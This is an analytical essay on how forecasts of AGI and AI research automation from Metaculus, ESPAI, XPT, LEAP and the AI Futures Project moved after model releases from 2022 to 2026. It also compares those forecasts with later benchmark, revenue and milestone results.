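- An automated coder in 2028 is compatible with general AI in the 2040s, because writing code is only part of one occupation.
- LEAP's impact scale has no dates, so a rise of 0.39 levels can't be converted into years.

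Even changes in one group's answers to one question need careful interpretation, because the significance of a change depends on how far away the event is. A six-month delay is a large change when the event was expected within a year, but it would be lost to rounding in a forecast for 2060.

### What it takes to credit an event

Crediting a release with moving a forecast requires one reading from shortly before the release and another from shortly after, with no other large event in between. The same people, or a very similar group, should have answered both times. Ideally, some forecasters also say what changed their minds, because a forecast can shift in the same week as a release without the release causing it.

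The move should also be larger than the forecast's ordinary fluctuations, which can be several months. At about 2 pm on 19 April 2022, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was November 2032. By 4:42 pm it was 14 June 2032, and by 5:34 the next morning it was 6 February 2032. None of the models usually credited with that spring's fall came out on either day. In June, the median moved two months further into the future over three days. A shift of less than a year on this question is therefore weak evidence that anything happened in AI, at least for 2022, when the crowd was small and growing.

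The grades below apply this standard to each candidate.

| Event | Close readings before and after? | Free of other large events? | Stable group? | Stated reasons? | Evidence that it moved forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model papers, spring 2022 | Yes, Metaculus | Yes, if taken together | No | Yes | Good for the papers together, fair for Gato |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes, Metaculus | Yes, for the first days | Unknown | Few | Weak for ChatGPT alone |
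| GPT-4, March 2023 | No | No | Unknown | Few | Weak for GPT-4 alone |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 together | 14 months apart, ESPAI | No | Similar samples | Few | Fair |
| Reasoning models, late 2024 | No | No | No | None found | Weak |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | No | No | Mostly | None found | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Within three months | No | Mostly | Yes, one person | Fair, towards later dates |
| Agentic coding tools, from late 2025 | Yes, on one question | No | Mostly | Yes, a few people | Good for those people, weak for crowds |
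| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three months apart | No | Mostly | None found | Weak |

### The model papers of spring 2022

The new readings show in much more detail how the forecast moved from 2042 to 2028 between spring and October. The median forecast for weakly general AI was about 2036 by 12 April, when people were discussing it in the forum thread *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). It was late 2032 a week later, and 30 January 2032 on 21 April. By 19 June it had reached 9 January 2029, and on 3 July it was slightly later, at 21 March 2029.

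Nearly all of the fall happened in about three months. The forecast dropped from 2042 to 2032 within weeks of the release of PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Chinchilla, a DeepMind paper on how best to divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. It dropped a further three years in the two months that include Gato's release. One forecaster, as described earlier, attributed an eight-year change to Gato.

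The timing and the reasons both fit, but the influx of newcomers described earlier changed the group. One commenter in the thread couldn't tell whether they were thinking carefully or following the crowd. The overnight fall of nine months in April seems to reflect attention more than evidence. But the papers drew that attention, so they may have moved the median without persuading anyone.

That would help explain why ESPAI respondents' forecasts didn't change. AI Impacts chose whom to invite, so excited newcomers could not enter the sample. Researchers may also have needed more time, since a paper on the best use of a computing budget can take a while to change what someone expects for 2060. Part of the shift ESPAI recorded in 2023 could be a late reaction to the work of early 2022.

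### ChatGPT and GPT-4

People often treat ChatGPT as the turning point. 80,000 Hours, for example, takes the 13-year fall in the HLMI date as a sign that researchers were as surprised as everyone else by the success of ChatGPT and large language models. That is plausible, but ESPAI can't isolate ChatGPT's part. Both releases fall in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months" between two rounds. Suppose ChatGPT moved the date by *c* years, GPT-4 by *g* years and everything else by *r* years. All that the survey reveals is that:

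*c* + *g* + *r* = 13

ChatGPT could have contributed ten years of the 13-year shift and GPT-4 three, or the reverse. Each could also have contributed four, with the other five due to earlier papers, open letters and press coverage. A larger sample would make the 13-year figure more precise but wouldn't show how much each event contributed. Measuring that would have required another survey round between December 2022 and early March 2023, and AI Impacts didn't run one.

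It is still reasonable to credit the two releases jointly, because the HLMI date moved far more in the interval that contains both than in the intervals before and after it. The samples were similar enough that a change in respondents is unlikely to explain the shift. However, the evidence does not include respondents' reasons for their answers.

Metaculus forecasts update daily, so they should make it possible to separate the effects of the releases. The recorded median for weakly general AI was 2028, with no month given, on 31 October 2022 and 30 October 2027 on 9 December. It therefore moved 2 to 14 months earlier over a period that includes ChatGPT's first nine days. *The end of the world is getting nearer* asked whether ChatGPT had moved the forecast and concluded, "If so, not by much."

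The December reading came nine days after ChatGPT's release, which may have been too soon to show its full effect. Many users would have needed longer to try the chatbot, and others would have revised their forecasts only when they next visited the site. By 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out, the median was about mid-2025, more than two years earlier than in December. The 15 weeks between the readings therefore include both the delayed effect of ChatGPT and the immediate effect of GPT-4, and neither these readings nor ESPAI can separate the two.

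One of the few stated reasons supports both releases as causes of the shift. In March 2023, an anonymous commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* replied to the argument that people should already have expected such systems because some insiders had been using them for years. The commenter wrote that news about AGI had sounded to outsiders as breathless as a cryptocurrency scam, and that only direct access could show them that GPT-4 worked and that IBM's Watson had not. On this view, the public release mattered more than the underlying advance, which would explain why a free chatbot could move people who had ignored the papers of the previous spring.

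ChatGPT is slightly more likely than GPT-4 to have prompted Samotsvety's revision, since the team published it in January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release. But the team's earlier forecast dates from some point in 2022, so the team could have been responding to the spring papers as well.

### Reasoning models and AI 2027

The available readings show little sign that OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, shortened forecasts of research automation. The median forecast for weakly general AI moved later, from January 2026 in spring 2023 to December 2026 in December 2024, a period that included o1's release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, too close to the second reading for many people to have reacted.

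The forecast date for the first general AI system moved from 2032 in May 2024 to 2031 that December, a smaller change than the forecast's normal fluctuations. Undated copies of the question show a larger drop. If that drop happened in the weeks after o3, it would be decent evidence that o3 had an effect, but it could just as well have happened in another month.

ESPAI's December 2024 round is equally hard to interpret. The HLMI date moved earlier by five years. Respondents had about three months to form a view of o1, but they had also seen fourteen months of better chatbots, falling prices and colleagues using AI to write code.

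In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its coding and then its research within a few years. Unlike the other events that might have moved forecasts, it involved no new AI capability, so it could only have moved them by persuading forecasters.

Both Metaculus dates moved later between the turn of the year and that summer, by five months for weakly general AI and a year for the first general AI system. There is no sign that the scenario made the crowd's dates earlier, though it may have kept them from moving even later, and it may have persuaded many people who don't use Metaculus. Its authors also moved their forecasts later during the same year.

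### GPT-5

Of all releases before 2026, GPT-5 has the most direct link to a change in forecasts of research automation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development before the start of 2028.

The author argued that full automation before 2028 would probably first require models to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which looked unlikely by the start of 2028. Even if models managed this, reaching full automation in the time left also looked unlikely. The author concluded that most routes to automation before 2028 now required a large breakthrough that departed from existing trends.

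The same evidence could have moved the forecast for 2033 in the opposite direction. Progress in 2025 had followed METR's time-horizon trend, which made it more reasonable to extrapolate that trend and so raised the chance of full automation by 2033. The author took this seriously but gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress, which had seemed quite possible at the start of the year. A release that matched the trend was therefore a reason for anyone who had expected faster progress to push their forecast later. The title also refers to "2025 so far", so even this forecaster didn't attribute the whole update to one model.

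Metaculus users' forecasts moved in the same direction in the three months after the release, but the delayed correction of old forecasts and the wider disappointment with reasoning models, both described earlier, could also explain that change.

The reasons that users posted under the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) are poor evidence of why its median moved. By 30 October 2025, users had listed five "key factors", which were a Chinese war over Taiwan, reliable chains of more than 50 agent steps, delays to power grids and export controls, long contracts for computing power, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. None of them refers to a specific AI model. The page also labels reliable agents as a reason for a later date, which is hard to understand.

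### Agentic coding tools

The AI Futures Project has published more of its reasoning about research automation than any other group covered here. Its forecasts come from a few people who set the inputs of a shared model and then adjust the results using their judgement. They read each other's work and sometimes defer to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters working independently.

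When the group published *AI 2027*, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he chose a later date to allow for unnoticed errors. The group now forecasts an automated coder, which is a somewhat less demanding milestone. By the start of 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was early 2032. Because this milestone is easier, his forecast had lengthened by more than the two years between the dates.

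At least part of the lengthening in 2025 came from the correction to the group's model described earlier. Someone looking only at the dates might have attributed it to GPT-5 or some other disappointment, a mistake that published reasons can rule out.

The direction reversed in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. This is the clearest case of named forecasters shortening a forecast about part of AI research because of agentic coding. It meets every condition except isolation, because several strong coding models came out that winter and the time-horizon trend combines many of them.

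The group's next update, in August, shortened its forecasts only slightly but changed much of the method. The group now preferred coding uplift to the time horizon as a guide. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The model tracks uplift minus one, which therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

Kokotajlo adjusted the two-month doubling time because Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable Anthropic model, had arrived ahead of the long-term trend. Correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought progress felt slower. He also thought employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, although a constant bias would not alter the trend much. A METR study had found a speedup of only 1.04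 to 1.2 times, which METR itself thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

A third member, Brendan Halstead, cited preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He took them as evidence that human-level coding was also closer than the group had thought. He still considered the forecasting model overconfident, and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

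The August shift is too small and too hard to separate from changes in method to attribute to any release. The group's decision to stop allowing for slowdowns would by itself tend to make dates earlier.

Metaculus forecasts moved in both directions. The date for the first general AI system moved 14 months earlier between 29 January and 15 March 2026. That timing is consistent with a response to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but by June the date had moved five months later again. The date for weakly general AI moved seven months later between November 2025 and June 2026. If coding agents had changed the crowd's general view of AI, both dates should have moved earlier, unless the obstacles to resolving the weakly general AI question have little to do with capability.

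LEAP's matched comparison uses a stable group of forecasters, which Metaculus lacks. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all came out during the nine months it covers, so it can't show which of them, if any, moved the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't name any event as the cause in its summary. It reports that in the wave on AI research and development, panelists' written rationales disagreed even where their forecasts pointed the same way. Some attributed high valuations and new data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without adding staff. The second argument is about agents in general and doesn't show when its supporters came to believe it.

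The same panel could provide a much better test, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, four days after the wave on AI research and development opened. Comparing answers from before and after that day would narrow the window from months to days. Early and late respondents may differ in other ways, but their answers to previous waves could help correct for that.

### After GPT-6 Astra

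Metaculus is the only repeated series here with a forecast made after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. Between July and October, the forecast date moved almost one year earlier on one question and about two years earlier on the other. These are the largest moves since 2023 in which both dates became earlier.

Astra's release is an obvious possible cause of the fall, but the readings are three months apart, and other events could have contributed. Claude Opus 5 came out two days before the first reading, too late for most users to have taken it into account by then. Portfolio also describes weeks of almost daily warnings from industry insiders about the dangers of AI. Such warnings can shift forecasts by drawing attention to the subject, as the excitement of April 2022 probably did. A weekly series of forecasts from August to October, with comments from users who had revised their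 dates, would show whether the fall began with Astra's release or with the warnings.

Forecasts from the other groups don't yet show whether Astra's release changed their views. The AI Futures Project last revised its forecast in August, before the release, and LEAP last collected answers to its repeated question in the spring. The October poll that Playtech describes came after the release, but there is no earlier round to compare it with.

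## How did the forecasts compare with what happened?

Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests by 2025, and superforecasters underestimated it more than specialists did. One-year forecasts made at the start of 2025 were much closer on test scores, but they predicted barely half the revenue that AI companies reached. LEAP's panelists also forecast too low in late 2025, and probably in spring 2026. Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving at about 65%, and later about 75%, of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*.

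Nobody can yet score forecasts of research automation itself, because the median dates for the questions closest to it are still in the future. The forecasts that can be scored are about benchmarks, narrow tasks, company revenue and similar measures. They test whether forecasters understood how fast AI was improving, but not whether they know how much improvement research automation requires. A person could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong by decades about when research will be automated.

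### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The XPT closed in October 2022. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, including four about how AI would perform on tests. Three of these covered MATH, a set of competition problems for school students; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main worldwide mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

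The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result AI systems achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
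| Gold level at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If superforecasters' probabilities were well calibrated, events they considered as unlikely as the IMO result would happen about once in 43 tries. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, since people who make many forecasts will sometimes see unlikely things happen. Chance is a less plausible explanation for four results that all went further than expected.

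The experts did better on all four questions, but the questions are far from independent, because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of the results. If the four results are treated as one observation, they favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by only two to four to one. If the questions were independent, the ratios in the last column could be multiplied together, giving about 65 to 1. The true figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the low end.

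This advantage did not extend to the rest of the tournament. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real amount was 0.01 million. Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Part of their lead on the AI questions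 may come from a habit of expecting a lot from their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not outperform trend extrapolation.

This result covers all 38 questions together and is weak evidence about AI in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple rules do well on unlikely events that do not happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these two kinds. Predicting no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The participants also showed some skill at forecasting, since they were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would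 have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, so accuracy on these questions is not yet a guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust, at least on that subject. More XPT questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

### Milestones dated after they had arrived

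ESPAI's narrow tasks provide a longer record, because AI Impacts has asked about the same tasks since 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the median answers from 2016 and 2022 with the years when he thought AI systems had achieved each task. He did not use the averaged curves behind ESPAI's headline dates, so the forecast years he gives can differ from the published ones.

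The 2016 forecasts held up well. Alexander counted six milestones that respondents had placed too early and six that they had placed too late. Respondents were wrong about only one thing they had been 90% sure of, which was that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. Nine milestones had arrived by the time Alexander wrote, all before their median forecast dates. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. The table shows six of the nine.

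| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Year achieved, on Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good history essay for a high-school class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
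| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |

AI systems had achieved the first three milestones in the table before the 2022 survey opened. For example, a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. Survey respondents still put the three milestones three to five years in the future.

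Respondents may have assumed that questions about tasks AI had already achieved must mean something harder, since the survey was about the future. Alexander checked this with five milestones that AI had not met when respondents answered. He and his fellow judges thought ChatGPT met all five when it came out, about four months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for the five ranged from four to ten years, so respondents were just as wrong about tasks that AI was about to achieve.

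Some of the grades are generous. In the full wording, which Grace and colleagues reproduce, one milestone requires an AI to explain its moves concisely and completely in any computer game that machines play well. Another requires it to answer any easily searchable question better than an expert with internet access. ChatGPT probably did neither in 2022. Alexander, who calls the grading "hard and subjective", also treats two tasks inconsistently. His table for the 2016 survey counts transcribing accented speech and making a realistic video of a scene from a new angle as achieved, but his table for the 2022 survey does not. Counting them as achieved in both tables would make the 2022 respondents look worse, since they had predicted both for 2027.

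With stricter grading, fewer milestones would count as early, but the forecasts for poker and Python would still be wrong. The 2022 respondents clearly underestimated short-term progress, though "eight out of nine" may overstate how badly they did.

Alexander thinks respondents go by how far away a task sounds and give roughly the same number of years whenever they are asked. In both rounds, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, moderately hard ones five to ten years away, and the hardest about fifty. These were good guesses in 2016. By 2022, AI had already done many of the moderately hard tasks or was months from doing them, so the same estimates were far too long. If he is right, the 2016 survey did well partly by luck.

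Respondents in 2022 were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve tasks. The correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks AI achieved was only 0.1 to 0.2. ESPAI respondents put research among the last things AI would do, and their record gives little reason to trust that ranking. However, that record is based on a small number of achieved tasks, none of which is close to research.

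### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

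Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, while the researchers who answered ESPAI in December 2024, using the same definition, gave 2042. Three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

The survey included five benchmarks related to AI research and development:

- RE-Bench, METR's open-ended machine-learning research tasks
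- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problems from Python software projects
- Cybench, tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions
- OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document
- FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
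| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench is the closest of these to research automation. A score of 0 matches each task's starting program, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Participants correctly predicted that AI would go from well below the expert level to slightly above it within a year. But the result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

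Epoch AI warns that doing well on RE-Bench tasks does not imply that AI can automate research and development. The tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while research at an AI company can involve millions of lines of code.

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some participants thought the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it wrote this when the recorded result was 66.3%. The corrected result of 72.6% doubles the error to almost 13 points. OSWorld scores are also hard to compare over time, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

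The FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the result, partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the combined forecast was closer than either group's.

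Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, almost exactly what good calibration would produce. Coverage varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Between 127 and 149 people gave usable ranges for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other participants.

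Participants' forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks, especially on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of participants' 80% confidence ranges included that figure.

An outdated starting point explains part of the error. The survey told participants that the three companies had $4.7 billion in annualised revenue, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated about $6.4 billion for the end of the year. If participants worked from the figure they saw, the error has two parts:

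- Starting point: 6.4 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 1.4
- Growth during 2025: actual growth of 4.8 times, against an expected 3.4 times, a ratio of about 1.4

These multiply to 1.9, the factor by which revenue exceeded the forecast. On this rough calculation, the old figure and the unexpectedly fast growth contributed about equally. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because many participants wrote that they were extrapolating annual growth of two to three times, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

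Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The category closest to research automation was model autonomy, which covers an AI's ability to improve itself. Participants gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from low to medium, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. These outcomes depend partly on how OpenAI applies its own rules, so they are weaker evidence than test scores. OpenAI dropped another category, persuasion, before the year ended.

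### Why were the one-year forecasts closer?

The AI Digest participants had a much easier task than the XPT participants. They forecast one year ahead instead of nearly three, so errors about the pace of progress had less time to build up. They also answered after the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, when companies were clearly investing heavily in the methods behind those scores.

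Recent baselines probably helped forecasters too. The survey listed the best current score for each benchmark, and the organisers updated some of these after o3. Participants had an outdated baseline for company revenue, and they underestimated it by a larger proportion than any benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, some people reasoned from the old score of 55%, but the median forecast was still too high.

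The participants had also selected themselves, and people who read a monthly newsletter about AI progress and volunteer to make predictions are likely to know the benchmarks well. Epoch AI found no evidence that short timelines also helped, even though AI improved quickly in 2025. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = .39). Close attention to AI therefore seems a better explanation for the participants' performance than optimism about AI progress.

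Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters. The lack of a difference between the groups is consistent with this, although participants with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. One good year on benchmarks can't show which of the two people has the better view of research automation.

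### The expert panel still came in low

LEAP's experts had some of the same advantages in late 2025 but still underestimated progress in coding. In the wave on AI research and development, which closed on 20 December, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

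A reader objected in a comment that this jump rests on very few problems. The set had only 15, so solving one raised a model's score by almost 7 percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no earlier model had solved.

The result is still surprising, though less so given this objection. A forecast of 14% means about two problems out of 15. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it would solve five or more in about 5% of attempts. Luck could explain the result, but it isn't the most likely explanation.

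The question also asked for the best score rather than a typical one. Several companies release models each year and the problem set changes, so there are many chances for an unusually high result, and a small problem set makes such results more common. A forecaster who expected average performance of 14% should therefore have predicted a higher best score, and some of the experts' error may come from overlooking this. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

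The spring 2026 wave produced a similar result for METR's time horizon. Panelists forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With more than seven months of the year left, that exceeded the public's forecast but was 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'.

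An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December would mean the time horizon doubling about every seven months, but the record doubled in under three weeks. Progress was surely slower than that, because the record changes only when METR publishes a measurement, and the new model may have been well above 1.5 hours before panelists started answering. Some of the error therefore comes from an outdated baseline, as with the AI Digest revenue question. The year-end result is not yet known, but the experts' and superforecasters' medians will be about right only if the best model in December is barely better than the one METR added in May.

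### How close are the research tasks?

For the ESPAI tasks that most resemble research, the evidence that AI has achieved them is mostly indirect. The table shows the forecasts alongside the closest evidence. The 2022 dates are the median answers that Alexander used, and the 2023 dates come from Grace and colleagues, who averaged respondents' probability curves.

| Task | Forecast date | Round | Closest evidence |
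|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2025 | 2022 | AI systems did this in 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2027 | 2022 | Gold level at the IMO, July 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 2033 or earlier | 2023 | 82% on Cybench, end of 2025 |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | about 2035 | 2023 | Above the human baseline on RE-Bench, end of 2025 |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | about 2042 | 2023 | Authors rejected both of two AI-run studies, July 2026 |

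Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American university students, in 2051. Respondents in 2022 said 2027. Gold at the IMO, a different contest, is a lower standard, since roughly one contestant in twelve wins it. Still, an AI system winning gold in July 2025 suggests that 2027 was about right or slightly late, and that 2051 was far too late. The 2022 respondents improved greatly on the earlier forecast for this question, but not for the easier tasks that Alexander graded.

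The security task requires an AI to find and fix a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, after reading a one-sentence description. Of the 33 tasks that respondents in 2023 expected within ten years, this one had the latest date. Cybench tests a related skill, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but not whether an AI can repair them without breaking anything else. Even so, a Cybench score of 82% by the end of 2025 suggests that the forecast of the early 2030s was too cautious.

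In ESPAI, an AI's replication must meet the standards of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers check published results. RE-Bench covers some of the engineering this requires, such as training and improving models. It doesn't test whether an AI can reconstruct an experiment from a paper that leaves out details, which is often the hard part of a replication. AI's rise above the human baseline on RE-Bench therefore makes the 2035 forecast look late, but it doesn't show that AI can already do the task.

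The paper-writing task is the closest to research automation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested a very similar task by giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies.

This is a useful test because the agents could not have copied the answers from the unpublished papers. The results also suggest that the remaining difficulty is in research judgement, not coding. However, there are only two studies, and the original authors may be stricter than conference reviewers because they know the subject closely and have their own version to compare with. The ESPAI standard is only that a leading conference could accept the paper.

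The rejections also don't show whether 2042 is a good forecast. A clear success in July 2026 would have shown that date to be far too late, but a failure is consistent with AI becoming able to do the task in 2028, in 2042, or at almost any other time after 2026. ESPAI's standard of feasibility also allows a year for building a suitable system, so general-purpose agents might fail at a task that already meets that standard.

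### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that overestimated the pace of progress. The group later estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, then revised this to about 75%. Developments that take 24 months in the scenario would take about 37 months at 65% of its pace, or 32 months at 75%.

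*AI 2027* describes one course of events in detail rather than giving a median forecast. When it came out, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a later median for the automation of coding, so he expected slower progress than in the scenario. The group also graded its own work and had to choose which developments to compare, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The comparison still shows that forecasters have not all erred in the same direction. Whether progress seems slow also depends on which forecast it is compared with, since three-quarters of the scenario's pace would still be much faster than most ESPAI respondents expected.

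The 2023 Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI were also too early, at least by the question's own criteria. In spring 2023 the median date was January 2026, but the question was still open in late October 2026. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because forecasters had put half of their probability on later dates and the judges could still backdate the answer. But the December 2022 forecast of October 2027 now looks better than the one made after GPT-4.

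Metaculus has a better record on shorter questions. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus did better than the formula both on AI questions and overall, but its advantage was smaller on AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25). AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

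The AI Digest participants also made some forecasts that were too high. They forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which was 7 points too high. Several of them reasoned that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is half solved and that companies train their models to do well on this one. But 88% was a demanding forecast, because all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. The participants also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

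## Were the updates too small or too large?

Nobody can yet show that any group revised its long-range forecasts by the wrong amount. Some evidence suggests that surveyed AI researchers responded to news too slowly, and some suggests that Metaculus users revised their forecasts too much after GPT-4, but all of this evidence can be explained in other ways. Formal tests of updating require many known outcomes or many revisions by the same people, and forecasts of research automation have too few of both.

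Forecasters who started too low did not necessarily update too little. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster expected AI to score 40% on some test in 2025, when the evidence at the time supported 60%. A new model then justifies raising anyone's forecast by 10 points. If she moves to 50%, she has reacted correctly to the news, though her forecast is still 20 points too low. If she jumps to 70%, her forecast is right, but she has updated three times as much as the news justified. The XPT closed before ChatGPT came out, so its low benchmark forecasts are evidence of what superforecasters believed in 2022, not of how they updated afterwards.

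### How to test an update

The tests rest on a property of rational probabilities, which is that nobody can predict which way they will move next. If *p*₀ is today's probability of an event and *p*₁ is next month's, then:

expected value of *p*₁ = *p*₀

A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance can consistently expect next month's news to move that forecast to either 60% or 20%, with equal chances, because these average 40%. But a forecaster who expects to say 50% next month already has a reason to say 50% today. One way to look for this inconsistency is to compare each revision with the one before. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, forecasters are taking in news too slowly.

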